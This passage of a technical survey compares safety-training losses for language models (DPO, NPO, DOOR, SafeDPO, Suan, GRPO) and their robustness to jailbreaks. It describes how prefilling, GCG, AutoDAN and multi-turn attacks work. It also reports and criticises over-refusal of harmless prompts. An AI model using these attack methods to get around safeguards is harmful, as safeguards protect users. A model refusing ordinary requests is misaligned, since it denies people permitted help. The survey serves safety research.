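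The most direct evidence comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that draws fresh answers throughout training. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers to a maths problem are correct, training pushes the probability of each correct answer up with a strength of 1.73 and that of each wrong one down with a strength of 0.58. If all eight get the same reward, their probabilities aren't pushed either way. A reward that records only whether an answer is safe would therefore give no push to a group of eight refusals, which avoids the contest between refusals that caused the damage on SORRY-Bench.

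Even so, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found displacement in GRPO. They applied a single update to small models for each maths problem and measured how the likelihood of the correct answers changed. Some correct answers barely gained likelihood, and others lost it. The worst cases involved wrong answers that were nearly right, such as a correct solution in the wrong format. Removing the downward push on wrong answers gave the correct answers much larger gains, but the model's average test performance was 1.3% lower. The researchers did better by weakening the push only on the tokens in wrong answers that most reduced the likelihood of correct ones.

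A later paper, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), followed the process over a longer run in models trained to answer questions with a search engine. Between about steps 60 and 120, correct answers steadily lost likelihood while the reward kept rising. The model was still answering more questions correctly, so much of the lost probability had presumably gone to other correct answers. After step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, the updates grew out of control and training collapsed.

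By training step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a correct answer, so penalizing those answers also penalized a search the model needed. The researchers added a separate penalty that applies only when an action becomes less likely, and only to the tokens responsible. This prevented the collapse and raised average scores over plain GRPO by 45% for a three-billion-parameter model and 37% for a seven-billion-parameter model.

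Fresh sampling therefore doesn't prevent displacement by itself, and displacement can go unnoticed for some time while the reward rises. These results may overstate the danger for harmlessness training, because right and wrong solutions to a problem often share most of their steps, whereas a refusal and a harmful answer usually diverge within a few words. The closest parallel in safety data is a reply that gives a warning and then harmful instructions. Lowering the probability of the whole reply would also lower the probability of the warning, which many safe answers need.

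## Tests that separate raising, ranking and rejecting

Researchers can also test the parts of a loss directly by training copies of one model with different parts and attacking each copy. Zhao, Cai and colleagues made the closest comparison of this kind. They trained one copy to imitate refusals, which raises the safe answer. They trained a second with negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers only the harmful answer, and a third with DPO, which ranks the two. They trained the last with their own method, dual-objective optimization for refusal (DOOR), which adds imitation and NPO together as separate terms.

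### How long the push on a refusal lasts

DPO uses the same weight to raise the refusal and lower the harmful answer, and that weight shrinks as the gap between them widens. Training therefore almost stops raising the refusal once the gap is wide, even if the refusal is still unlikely. Suppose a model refuses a request 1% of the time, gives one harmful answer from the training pairs 50% of the time, and gives other harmful answers the remaining 49%. With β = 0.5, the value in the study, the margin reaches 4 if the listed harmful answer falls to 0.017% while the refusal stays at 1%. DPO then pushes up the refusal's log-probability with a strength of β × 0.018, or 0.009. An imitation term has a strength of 1, more than 100 times as large, because its weight doesn't depend on the harmful answer.

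Cho and colleagues point out that the logarithm in the loss adds to the imbalance. Raising a refusal's probability from 50% to 60% increases its log-probability by only 0.18, while lowering a harmful answer's probability from 20% to 10% reduces its log-probability by 0.69. Both are changes of ten percentage points, but the second widens the margin almost four times as much.

Zhao and colleagues see a second advantage in how DOOR affects answers outside the data. Lowering one word's probability raises the other words' scores, as in the squeezing effect, and raising it lowers them. In DPO, the two pushes are equally strong, so these side effects cancel. In DOOR, they cancel only at the start, when imitation and NPO both have a weight of 1. By the time the harmful answer's implicit reward has fallen to −2, NPO's weight is 0.24, leaving a net downward push of 0.76 spread over everything the model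 is likely to write. A harmful answer outside the data that has become common gets a large share of that push.

The fading depends on β, however. With β = 0.1, the same change in probabilities gives a margin of only 0.8, and DPO still pushes the refusal up with a strength of 0.031. A developer can therefore delay the fading by lowering β, without adding an imitation term. The researchers used 0.5 for every method that has a β, so their experiments don't show how a better-tuned DPO would have done.

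### Practising the turn back to a refusal

Language models tend to continue an answer in the way it began. Prefilling attacks test this tendency by supplying the opening words of a harmful answer, as if the model had written them, and checking whether the model continues. Ordinary refusal training doesn't cover this situation, because every refusal in the data starts right after the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues added that practice. They cut a harmful answer off after a random number of tokens, k, placed the fragment after the prompt, and trained the model to write the refusal next:

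DOOR loss = −log π(y_w | x, first k tokens of y_l) − (2 / β) × log σ(−r̂(y_l))

The first term is imitation of the refusal y_w, and the second is the NPO loss on the harmful answer y_l.

The training set had only about 400 harmful prompts. The original model generated the refusals, and a copy trained to comply generated the harmful answers. The researchers also added 400 ordinary instructions with helpful replies to protect the model's general abilities, and trained for ten passes over the data.

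The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. The first four columns show attack success rates. AutoDAN is an automated attack like GCG, but it searches for readable adversarial prompts. The last column shows the share of the harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused, which should be low.

| Training | Answer begun badly | GCG | AutoDAN | Several turns | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
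| None (original model) | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| Imitation | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| Weighted DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

Imitation accounts for nearly all of the improvement on answers that begin badly. DOOR, which adds NPO to imitation, lowers the rate only from 7.1% to 5.5%. NPO helps more against GCG and AutoDAN, where adding it cuts attack success by about a third. Gemma-2-2B, the other model in the study, showed a similar pattern. Its rates on answers that begin badly were 1.0% for imitation, 6.0% for DPO and 0.9% for DOOR, and DOOR again reduced GCG's success by about a third compared with imitation.

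DPO was three times as vulnerable as imitation when the answer began with harmful text, but did about as well as imitation against GCG and AutoDAN. A general weakness of ranking would not easily explain that difference. The GCG and AutoDAN figures probably understate the danger for every method, because the researchers optimised the attacks against the original model and reused them on the trained copies, whereas an attacker with access to a trained copy could optimise new attacks against it.

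In the published graphs, NPO's results on answers with a harmful opening are closer to DPO's than to imitation's. NPO and DPO mainly changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens, while imitation with practice at turning back also changed later ones. The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the words of its training refusals after a harmful opening. DPO reduced this probability below the original model's, another case of likelihood displacement.

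Even so, DPO cut attack success on such answers from 54.7% to 21.0%, and it must have done so without making those particular refusals more likely. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, only checked whether each answer broke a safety policy, so the model may have refused in different words or produced text of little use.

### Imitation without the practice

The imitation row in the table comes from a model trained on examples of turning back. Zhao and colleagues tested DPO with and without such examples, but their table doesn't show which version it reports. If the DPO row comes from the version without them, the difference between 7.1% and 21.0% is partly due to the training data. Their graphs show that the examples helped DPO too, though less than they helped imitation. Some of DPO's disadvantage therefore seems real, but how much is uncertain.

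None of the models in the study by Zhang, Yang and colleagues had any of this practice, so the study shows how much it matters. Its NPO-type method also trains models to imitate refusals, so it has the same two parts as DOOR. The table shows attack success rates on new questions. The untreated models were trained only on ordinary conversations.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, begun badly | Mistral-7B, begun badly | Llama-3.1-8B, GCG | Mistral-7B, GCG |
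|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 87% | 92% | 73% | 87% |
| Imitation | 88% | 85% | 68% | 84% |
| DPO, large β | 12% | 0% | 34% | 28% |
| DPO, small β | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Imitation plus NPO-type term | 0% | 0% | 4% | 5% |

Here DPO worked better than imitation, the reverse of the earlier result. Imitation gave almost no protection when the answer had already begun harmfully, while DPO with a small β stopped every attack. Adding the term that lowers the probability of the harmful answer cut the attack success rate on Llama from 88% to 0%, compared with a drop from 7.1% to 5.5% in the DOOR study. Against this attack, training a model to recover from a harmful start and training it to make harmful answers less likely seem to be partly interchangeable. A model with neither kind of training is vulnerable, and one that already has either gains little from adding the other.

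Zhang and colleagues' perplexity results suggest how the push against harmful answers works. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, and its inverse is the typical probability of a token in that text. For harmful answers to the new questions, Llama's typical token probability was 58% without safety training, 57% after imitation, 45% after DPO with a large β, and about one in 855,000 after DPO with a small β. When tokens are that improbable, supplying the first few words of a harmful answer no longer helps an attacker.

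Imitation remained weak in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. Attacks that supplied a bad start to the answer succeeded 90% of the time with no safety training, 91% with imitation and 0% with the combined method. For hand-written adversarial prompts, imitation reduced the success rate from 42.7% to 22.9%, and the combined method reduced it to 0.2%. The combined method did not change the model's score for general conversation.

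*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why imitation needs practice at refusing after a harmful fragment. Training changes little on a token that the model already predicts with 99% probability, because the push on the token's score is proportional to the remaining 1%. Once a refusal or a harmful answer has begun, its later tokens are usually predictable. The paper proves that under these conditions both imitation and DPO learn almost entirely from the early tokens. DOOR's constant weight doesn't avoid this problem by itself, because it applies to the log-probability of the whole refusal, most of which comes from the opening. When a refusal follows a harmful fragment, its first words are surprising, so the model can learn from them even though they come later in the answer.

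The theory predicts that DPO will be shallow too, which fits the DOOR study but not the 0% in the table above. The proof requires later tokens to stay predictable throughout training. DPO with a small β evidently made them very unpredictable, at least in harmful answers, so the proof probably doesn't apply to that training run.

### Giving some words more weight

The weighted version of DOOR strengthens imitation on the words that turn an answer around. Each token of the refusal gets the weight

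w_t = [π_DPO(y_t) / π_ref(y_t)]^(1/τ), with τ = 5

Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far. A word gets a weight of 2 if a DPO-trained copy of the model assigns it 32 times the probability that the reference model does, and a weight of 0.5 if the copy assigns it 1/32 of the reference model's probability. Ranking therefore still has a role, because it identifies the words that distinguish a refusal from compliance, even though the final loss contains no ranking term.

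After a harmful opening, words such as "cannot" received high weights. Zhao and colleagues found that the weighted model also unlearned the later parts of harmful answers better. They think this is because refusals and harmful answers share many ordinary words. Plain imitation raises the probability of those words while NPO lowers it, and smaller weights on them reduce the conflict.

The extra gain was modest. When an answer had already begun harmfully, attack success fell from 5.5% to 3.4%. GCG attacks worked equally well against both versions. Other formulas for the weights gave similar robustness, so the exact formula seems unimportant.

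### Imitation first, ranking second

Developers can also use imitation and ranking one after the other. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) tested each method alone and then both in sequence. Its "patch" is a list of 50 learned vectors placed before the prompt, while the model stays frozen. The first stage trains the patch to make the model imitate a safer reference model. The second uses DPO to train the patch so that the model prefers the safer model's answers to the original model's.

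They ran this comparison on toxic language. Imitation alone kept the text fluent but left toxicity close to the original level. DPO alone reduced toxicity but greatly increased perplexity, which was measured with a separate model as a sign of unnatural text. Imitation followed by DPO gave low toxicity with much better fluency than DPO alone. After the imitation stage, the patched model preferred the safer of two answers about 50% of the time, no better than chance, and this figure rose only once DPO began. This result fits Hamdan and Yuret's finding that correct examples barely teach a model to reject plausible wrong ones.

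The table shows the full two-stage patch's results on prompts chosen to elicit toxic text. The toxic rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 answers was toxic.

| Model | Toxic rate, original | Toxic rate, patched | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 12.5% | 8.67 | 10.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 45.8% | 8.04 | 14.40 |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 12.5% | 9.09 | 12.55 |

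Perplexity still rose with both stages, so imitation limits the increase DPO causes but does not eliminate it. The two stages together also involve more training than either alone. For the DPO stage, Arif and colleagues kept a pair only if the preferred answer scored below a fixed toxicity threshold and well below the other answer. As in SafeDPO, the ranking loss therefore relied on an absolute judgement made beforehand as well as on comparisons.

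The same two-stage method reduced attack success on 320 harmful requests from about 70% to 0% for three models. This second result doesn't separate the effects of the two stages. All three patched models' perplexities match those of the reference models to four decimal places, which is odd for models that sample their answers at random.

In this study, β had the opposite effect to the one Zhang and colleagues found. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 halved toxicity, from about 0.24 to 0.12, and made the text less fluent. The two results may be compatible. Each DPO training step is proportional to β, so a larger value speeds up early progress, while a smaller value lets a long run move further before the updates shrink. A patch with few parameters and a low learning rate may never get past the early phase, where a larger β helps.

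*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) also added a ranking stage, DPO, after imitation, working in Hausa, a West African language. Models refused every harmful test prompt both before and after DPO, so the test couldn't detect a gain in safety. DPO did make the model better at telling which requests to refuse, as refusals of harmless prompts fell from 40.5% to 11.0%. It did not reward writing better Hausa, which the model had to learn in the imitation stage.

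### Taking one part away

Removing a term from a working combination shows what that term contributes. When Zhang and colleagues removed the imitation of refusals from their combined method, both models answered harmful questions with meaningless repetition. This output is harmless, but it gives the person asking no explanation or safer alternative. Without the examples of ordinary conversation, Llama kept its knowledge but largely lost the ability to hold a conversation. Its score for general conversation fell from 6.78 to 3.23 out of 10, while its accuracy on a broad knowledge test dropped by only about one percentage point.

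A weaker version of this test reduces a term's weight. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes halving the weight on refusal training for harmful prompts. The share of safe answers fell from 96% to 86% on one test and from 98% to 88% on another, although the model answered more harmless prompts. So the strength of the raising term matters even without a ranking or rejecting term.

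Comparisons outside safety suggest that the starting model determines which term matters most. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports reinforcement learning on reasoning problems using only correct answers or only wrong ones. For models that were already strong, either set produced most of the gain from using both. For weak models, training on only the correct answers worked better than training on only the wrong ones. When training lowers the probability of a bad answer, a strong model can shift that probability to good answers it already has, whereas a weak model must first learn them.

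If the same holds for refusals, pushing down harmful answers should work best on models that already refuse fairly often, such as the instruction-tuned Llama models in the DOOR study and in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The Portuguese model trained by Menezes and colleagues almost never refused, and DPO didn't change that even with about 28,400 pairs of harmless and harmful answers. A direct test of this explanation would run all the losses, with the same pairs, on both a model that often refuses and one that rarely does. No study has done this yet.

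*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) found that imitating correct code worked as well as the best method that also used wrong examples, while DPO on the same pairs collapsed. The task was to fill a gap in a program, which requires the model to stop at exactly the right place. Under DPO, the model could lower its loss by favouring any text unlike the wrong example, including text that ran past the gap. Imitation is enough for this task because a gap usually has one correct filling, but harmful requests are harder to cover by imitation because each has many acceptable and many unacceptable replies.

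### Conversations and less obvious harms

Multi-turn attacks begin with innocent questions and gradually approach the harmful request. None of the losses in the DOOR study gave much protection against them. In the Llama test of 94 conversations, the original model gave a harmful final answer in 49, compared with 48 after training with imitation, 49 with DPO, 46 with DOOR and 42 with the weighted version of DOOR. These small differences are weak evidence about which loss is better. On Gemma, the weighted version did best, with harmful final answers in 34.7% of conversations, compared with 44.6% for DPO and 52.5% for DOOR.

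Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models did poorly because their safety training contained no long conversations. The test may also have made refusal harder. An automated attacker had held each conversation with the original model, and the trained copies were given that model's earlier replies, so a copy that would have refused at the second turn had no chance to do so. But the attacker couldn't adapt its questions to the trained copy, which made the test easier than a live attack.

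Lowering the probability of harmful answers also works less well when the harm has no typical wording. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama with their combined method, then ran GCG attacks on it using 240 questions from 16 risk categories. Many failures involved bias or other implicit harms, such as a request to sort people's profiles by nationality. Others depended on context or policy, such as a question about building a chemical sprayer, which could be used in a garden or in an attack. Training had made the model unlikely to write the phrases and steps that harmful instructions share, but a biased ranking of job applicants can be written without them.

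## Over-refusal and loss of quality

A model that declines every request has an attack success rate of zero, so a better safety score can simply mean that the model refuses more of everything. *DOG-DPO* (2026) raises this possibility about its own results and checks them with the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, counting a partial refusal as half a refusal, and with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

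Kim and colleagues also tested SafeDPO on XSTest, whose harmless prompts look dangerous. One is a question about how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty.

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe prompts answered harmlessly |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness comparisons | 0% | 14.5% |
| The same, minus pairs with an unsafe preferred answer | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness comparisons | 4% | 81.5% |
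| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

The SafeDPO model gave no harmful answers, but it refused three times as many harmless prompts as the model trained with DPO on harmlessness comparisons. Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to their strict goal, under which unsafe answers have zero probability. But the optimal policy under that goal removes only unsafe answers and favours the most helpful of the rest, so it would still answer harmless prompts. The extra refusals must therefore come from the way training on some prompts changes the model's behaviour on others.

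### How refusing spreads

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyses DPO in a simplified model in which an answer's log-probability changes by a weighted sum of its features. Each training step on a pair moves the weights along the difference between the two answers' features.

Suppose there are only two features, one that marks any refusal and one that marks a refusal of a harmful request. If every training pair sets a refusal against a harmful answer, both weights grow at the same rate, so half of the added preference for refusal applies to every prompt. The table shows the results for β = 0.1, starting from a model that is equally likely to refuse a harmful request or comply with it and that refuses about 1 in 1,000 harmless questions.

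| Reward margin on the pairs | Complies with the harmful request | Refuses the harmless question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.005% | 13% |
| 2 | 1 in 500 million | 96% |

Widening the margin from 1 to 2 makes almost no practical difference to safety, but the model stops answering the harmless question. DPO would still widen the margin, because its weight on the pairs is 0.27 at a margin of 1. Adding pairs in which a helpful answer to a harmless question is preferred to a refusal would lower the general weight again.

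Real models have many more features that could separate the two kinds of prompt, but they show a similar coupling. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* examines the gradients of Llama-2-7B-Chat during safety training. Gradients from different harmful prompts are similar, so their effects add up. They also resemble the gradient for refusing a harmless look-alike prompt more than the gradient for answering it. The paper proves that a small training step on harmful prompts then makes refusing the look-alike more likely relative to answering it, as long as the shared directions have more influence than all the others. The model's internal states for harmful and look-alike prompts are visibly separate in the middle layers but increasingly overlap in later ones.

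That analysis concerns imitation, and the training data included correct, helpful answers to the look-alike prompts, so over-refusal is not unique to ranking losses. The paper's remedy removes the shared refusal directions from the gradients of look-alike prompts and adds a loss term that pushes the two groups of internal states apart. It reduced over-refusal by up to 14% more, in relative terms, than the next best method and slightly improved safety.

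DPO can make over-refusal severe. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO on pairs chosen by standard sampling raised safety to 100%, but the model then answered as few as 51.8% of harmless test prompts. The paper's own method of building pairs caused less over-refusal. It raised the share of safe responses on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, from 86.0% to 94.2%, but lowered the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered from 91.8% to 80.7%.

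### A push that fades sooner

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, designed a loss to avoid training too hard on pairs that are already in the right order. They first chose the gradient they wanted and then worked back to a loss with two terms:

preference term = −log σ(log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) + τ)

reference term = log cosh(½ log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]), summed over both answers

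loss = preference term + β × reference term

They set τ to 1 and β to 0.1. The function cosh(z) is (exp(z) + exp(−z)) / 2, so the reference term is zero when both answers have their reference probabilities and grows as either probability moves away from its reference value.

The preference term compares the two answers' probabilities directly, without the reference model. If D is the log of the preferred answer's probability divided by the dispreferred one's, the pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−D − τ). When the answers are equally likely, the weight is 0.27, compared with 0.5 without τ. It falls to 0.018 when the preferred answer is 20 times as likely as the other. Without τ, the preferred answer would have to be 55 times as likely for the weight to fall that far.

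In the terms of *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), SafeDPO's constant Δ is a target margin, so the gap must be wider before the push fades. Suan's τ has the opposite sign and acts as a target of −1. The two methods, both from the same year, therefore try to improve safety training by moving the target margin in opposite directions.

The size of τ matters less than the absence of β from Suan's preference term. At β = 0.1, DPO's weight falls to 0.018 only when the ratio between the two answers' probabilities is about 2 × 10¹⁷ times its value under the reference model. For SafeDPO with Δ = 10, the factor is about 6 × 10⁶⁰. Changing τ from 0 to 1 changes Suan's threshold by a factor of only 2.7.

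Using the probabilities themselves also changes how much weight each pair gets in training. Suan gives a pair very little weight if the model already strongly prefers the refusal. If the model strongly prefers the harmful answer, the weight stays close to 1 until the two answers are nearly in the right order. DPO gives both pairs a weight of 0.5 at the start.

The reference term pulls each answer back towards its reference probability with a strength of at most β / 2, or 0.05. If training could set the two log-probabilities independently, two answers that started out equally likely would end up with the preferred one about 13 times as likely as the other. Under DPO, this ratio keeps growing when the labels always favour the same answer.

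Unlike the DPO loss, the reference term also penalises a fall in the probabilities of both the preferred and the harmful answer. When Cherednichenko and Klypa trained Gemma-2, the probability of the preferred answers fell a lot under DPO and SafeDPO, while Suan largely prevented this. But the term applies equally to both answers, so it also penalises lowering the probability of the harmful one.

### Results on eight models

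Cherednichenko and Klypa tested the method on base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters and came from eight families (Mistral, Falcon, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Yi, DeepSeek and OLMo). The researchers first trained each model to imitate answers from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions, and then trained it for one pass on preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF.

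The table shows their results averaged over the eight models. The first column combines four sets of harmful requests: Malicious Instruct, HarmBench, AdvBench and SORRY-Bench. OR-Bench, like XSTest, contains harmless prompts that look dangerous. The quality score combines AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, with a language model grading each answer from 1 to 5.

| Training | Attack success | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals | Quality | MMLU accuracy |
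|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.05 | 59.0% |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.69 | 54.6% |
| IPO | 26.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 3.98 | 58.3% |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.70 | 49.9% |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.16 | 57.7% |

Suan kept over-refusal as low as IPO did, with less than half of IPO's attack success rate. Models trained with Suan also gave answers that scored slightly higher than those of models trained by imitation alone. When asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for teaching, Mistral trained with DPO declined and Mistral trained with SafeDPO said it was impossible, but Mistral trained with Suan gave a list of steps.

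Suan still gave nearly twice as many harmful answers as DPO on average, and DPO had the lower attack success rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Suppose 10,000 requests include 100 harmful ones and 500 harmless ones that look dangerous, and that the average rates apply, with the OR-Bench refusal rate used for those 500. The DPO model would give about 6 harmful answers and wrongly refuse about 160 requests, while the Suan model would give about 12 and refuse about 20. Avoiding 140 wrong refusals may justify six extra harmful answers if those answers are rude jokes, but not if they are instructions for a weapon.

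SafeDPO damaged some models far more than others. Gemma's AlpacaEval score fell from 4.37 to 2.13 and its MMLU accuracy from 64.3% to 33.2%, while Qwen's AlpacaEval score fell only from 4.31 to 4.03 and its MMLU accuracy from 69.9% to 69.2%. On NoveltyBench, which asks for several different answers to each prompt, SafeDPO's answers were the most varied but scored only 1.8 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.9 for Suan's. Suan did lower Mistral's accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 78.7% to 66.8%, below the 72.8% it reached with DPO.

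The comparison favours Suan in one respect, because Cherednichenko and Klypa chose its settings using Llama's results on AlpacaEval, Malicious Instruct and XSTest, which also count towards the averages above. The other methods ran with the default settings from their own papers. The choice of τ probably made little difference, though. As τ varied from 0.5 to 3, helpfulness stayed between 4.51 and 4.60, attack success between 9.8% and 12.3%, and XSTest refusals between 7.0% and 9.1%. With the chosen settings, the same model scores 4.60 for helpfulness in this sweep but 4.46 in the main results, a bigger difference than any between values of τ.

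DPO's over-refusal rate depends heavily on the setup. On XSTest, it was 4% in Kim and colleagues' test and 25.3% in Cherednichenko and Klypa's, and the studies had opposite results on whether DPO or SafeDPO refuses more. Kim and colleagues ranked answers by harmlessness, including pairs in which both answers were unsafe, while Cherednichenko and Klypa built their DPO pairs from the safe and unsafe labels. The studies also used different models and training settings.

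The harm benchmarks were mostly direct requests, and Cherednichenko and Klypa left adversarial attacks to future work. Some of these attacks supply the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. In experiments by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, DPO stopped such attacks by making the rest of the answer extremely improbable. Suan's reference term keeps answers near their reference probabilities, which works against such a large change, so it may offer less protection against these attacks.

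### When a low attack success rate means little

Cherednichenko and Klypa also varied β for DPO, SafeDPO and Suan on Llama-3.1. At β = 0.01, the quality of DPO's answers collapsed. To reach a margin of 4, the log of the two answers' probability ratio must change by 400 at β = 0.01, compared with 40 at β = 0.1, so training keeps widening the gap long after the pair is in the right order. They cite earlier work that also found DPO performed best with β near 0.1 and worse at 0.01 and at 1 or above.

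A broken model's attack success rate is a poor measure of its safety, because nonsense rarely contains usable instructions. If a model produces nonsense 90% of the time and gives a harmful answer in half of the remaining cases, its attack success rate is 5%, lower than DPO's average in the table. Yet it complies with half of the harmful requests it answers coherently. Further training that restored its fluency could bring the harmful answers back.

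In Suan, β multiplies only the reference term, and raising it moved the model steadily closer to the reference model. In DPO and SafeDPO, changing β did not predictably control how far the model moved from the reference. At every β tested, Suan refused fewer harmless prompts than the other two methods and gave more helpful answers.

### An earlier comparison of losses

In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) compared many more losses on one model, Falcon 11B. They trained it on 47,077 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with a safe and a less safe answer, and tested it on ALERT, a large set of harmful prompts with an adversarial version. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to judge the answers.

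DPO and IPO use only the difference between the answers' rewards, as does robust DPO, which allows for some wrongly labelled pairs. Three other losses score each answer separately. Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) pulls the preferred answer's implicit reward towards 0.5 and the dispreferred one's towards −0.5. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) compares each answer's reward with a common reference point. Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) uses

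−log σ(r̂(y_w)) − ½ log σ(−r̂(y_w)) − ½ log σ(−r̂(y_l))

The first two terms balance when the preferred answer's reward is log 2, or about 0.69. NCA therefore raises the safe answer's reward only up to that value, and the last term separately lowers the harmful answer's reward.

The final column of the table averages six tests of general ability, including instruction following, reasoning and mathematics.

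| Loss | Safe answers | Attack success | Instruction following | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.42% | 45.60% | 38.7% | 29.8% |
| IPO | 99.87% | 0.07% | 27.4% | 27.4% |
| Robust DPO | 99.86% | 0.06% | 38.7% | 29.9% |
| DPO | 99.30% | 1.04% | 37.3% | 29.3% |
| KTO | 98.67% | 1.11% | 36.3% | 29.3% |
| NCA | 97.97% | 3.47% | 37.1% | 30.2% |
| SPPO | 95.13% | 8.22% | 38.0% | 29.9% |

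The relative losses were the safest, and IPO and robust DPO also reduced toxicity the most. Even when the instructions told the model to be toxic, their average toxicity was at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the starting model reached 0.29 on prompts that weren't toxic themselves. SPPO reduced toxicity the least. Alami and colleagues consider NCA the best compromise because it preserved the model's general abilities while giving up about two percentage points of safety.

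Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which combines imitation of the safe answer with a ranking term and uses no reference model, barely improved safety. The share of safe answers rose only to 66.35%, and attacks still succeeded 33.06% of the time.

The evidence that training reduces ability is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Alami and colleagues emphasise a decline in mathematics, but the starting model solved only 1.2% of the problems, and the trained models solved between 0% and 1.5%. The fall in instruction following under IPO is much larger. By contrast, IPO preserved quality in the eight base models but did little for safety. A different target gap or length of training could explain the difference.

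Alami and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, so the models with the top scores might refuse many requests needlessly. The general tests are mostly multiple-choice, so they would reveal only some of these refusals.

### What each view costs

In these studies, a wide margin produced the lowest attack success rates but also many needless refusals and often worse answers. Beyond some point, more training pressure does not make a model safer, as Nguyen and colleagues found when they raised BSO's safety penalty. Choosing a margin is difficult because one that is more than wide enough for a direct request may be too narrow when an attacker supplies the first half of the answer.

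Stopping soon after the model ranks the safe answer higher has much smaller side effects. Suan comes closest to doing this, and its results suggest that much of DPO's later training on each pair makes the model refuse harmless prompts without making it safer. But Suan also adds a reference term, so the benefit may not come from the early stop alone. A fairer test would adjust every method to the same attack success rate and then compare over-refusal. DPO with a shorter training run might also reach an attack success rate of 11.7% with few needless refusals.

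Training a model to reject harmful answers, rather than only ranking them below safe ones, should in principle not affect harmless prompts, because the penalty depends on the answer's content and not the question's topic. Safe RLHF comes close to this, with 3.2% over-refusal and 84.5% harmless answers. DOOR, which combines a rejection term with imitation, left XSTest refusals almost unchanged on a Llama model that already refused about 40% of the prompts. Models trained with NCA and SPPO did well on general ability, but nobody measured how often they refused harmless requests.

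Raising the probability of the safe answer protects the quality of the model's language, but it can teach the model to refuse too broadly if nearly all the safe answers are refusals. The source of the safe answers may also matter. The *Index SLM Technical Report* compared human-written refusals with refusals its own model wrote under special instructions, and chose the model's.

The choice of prompts can ease the trade-off under any of the four views. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses different reinforcement learning objectives for harmful and harmless prompts. It prioritizes safety on harmful prompts, while on harmless ones the reward uses the minimum of several scores, so a needless refusal gets a low reward even if it is safe. For example, a refusal that scored 1 for safety, 1 for honesty and 0.1 for usefulness would have an average of 0.7 but a minimum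 of 0.1. The method also keeps the policy close to the reference model only on harmless prompts, so the policy can change a lot on harmful ones.
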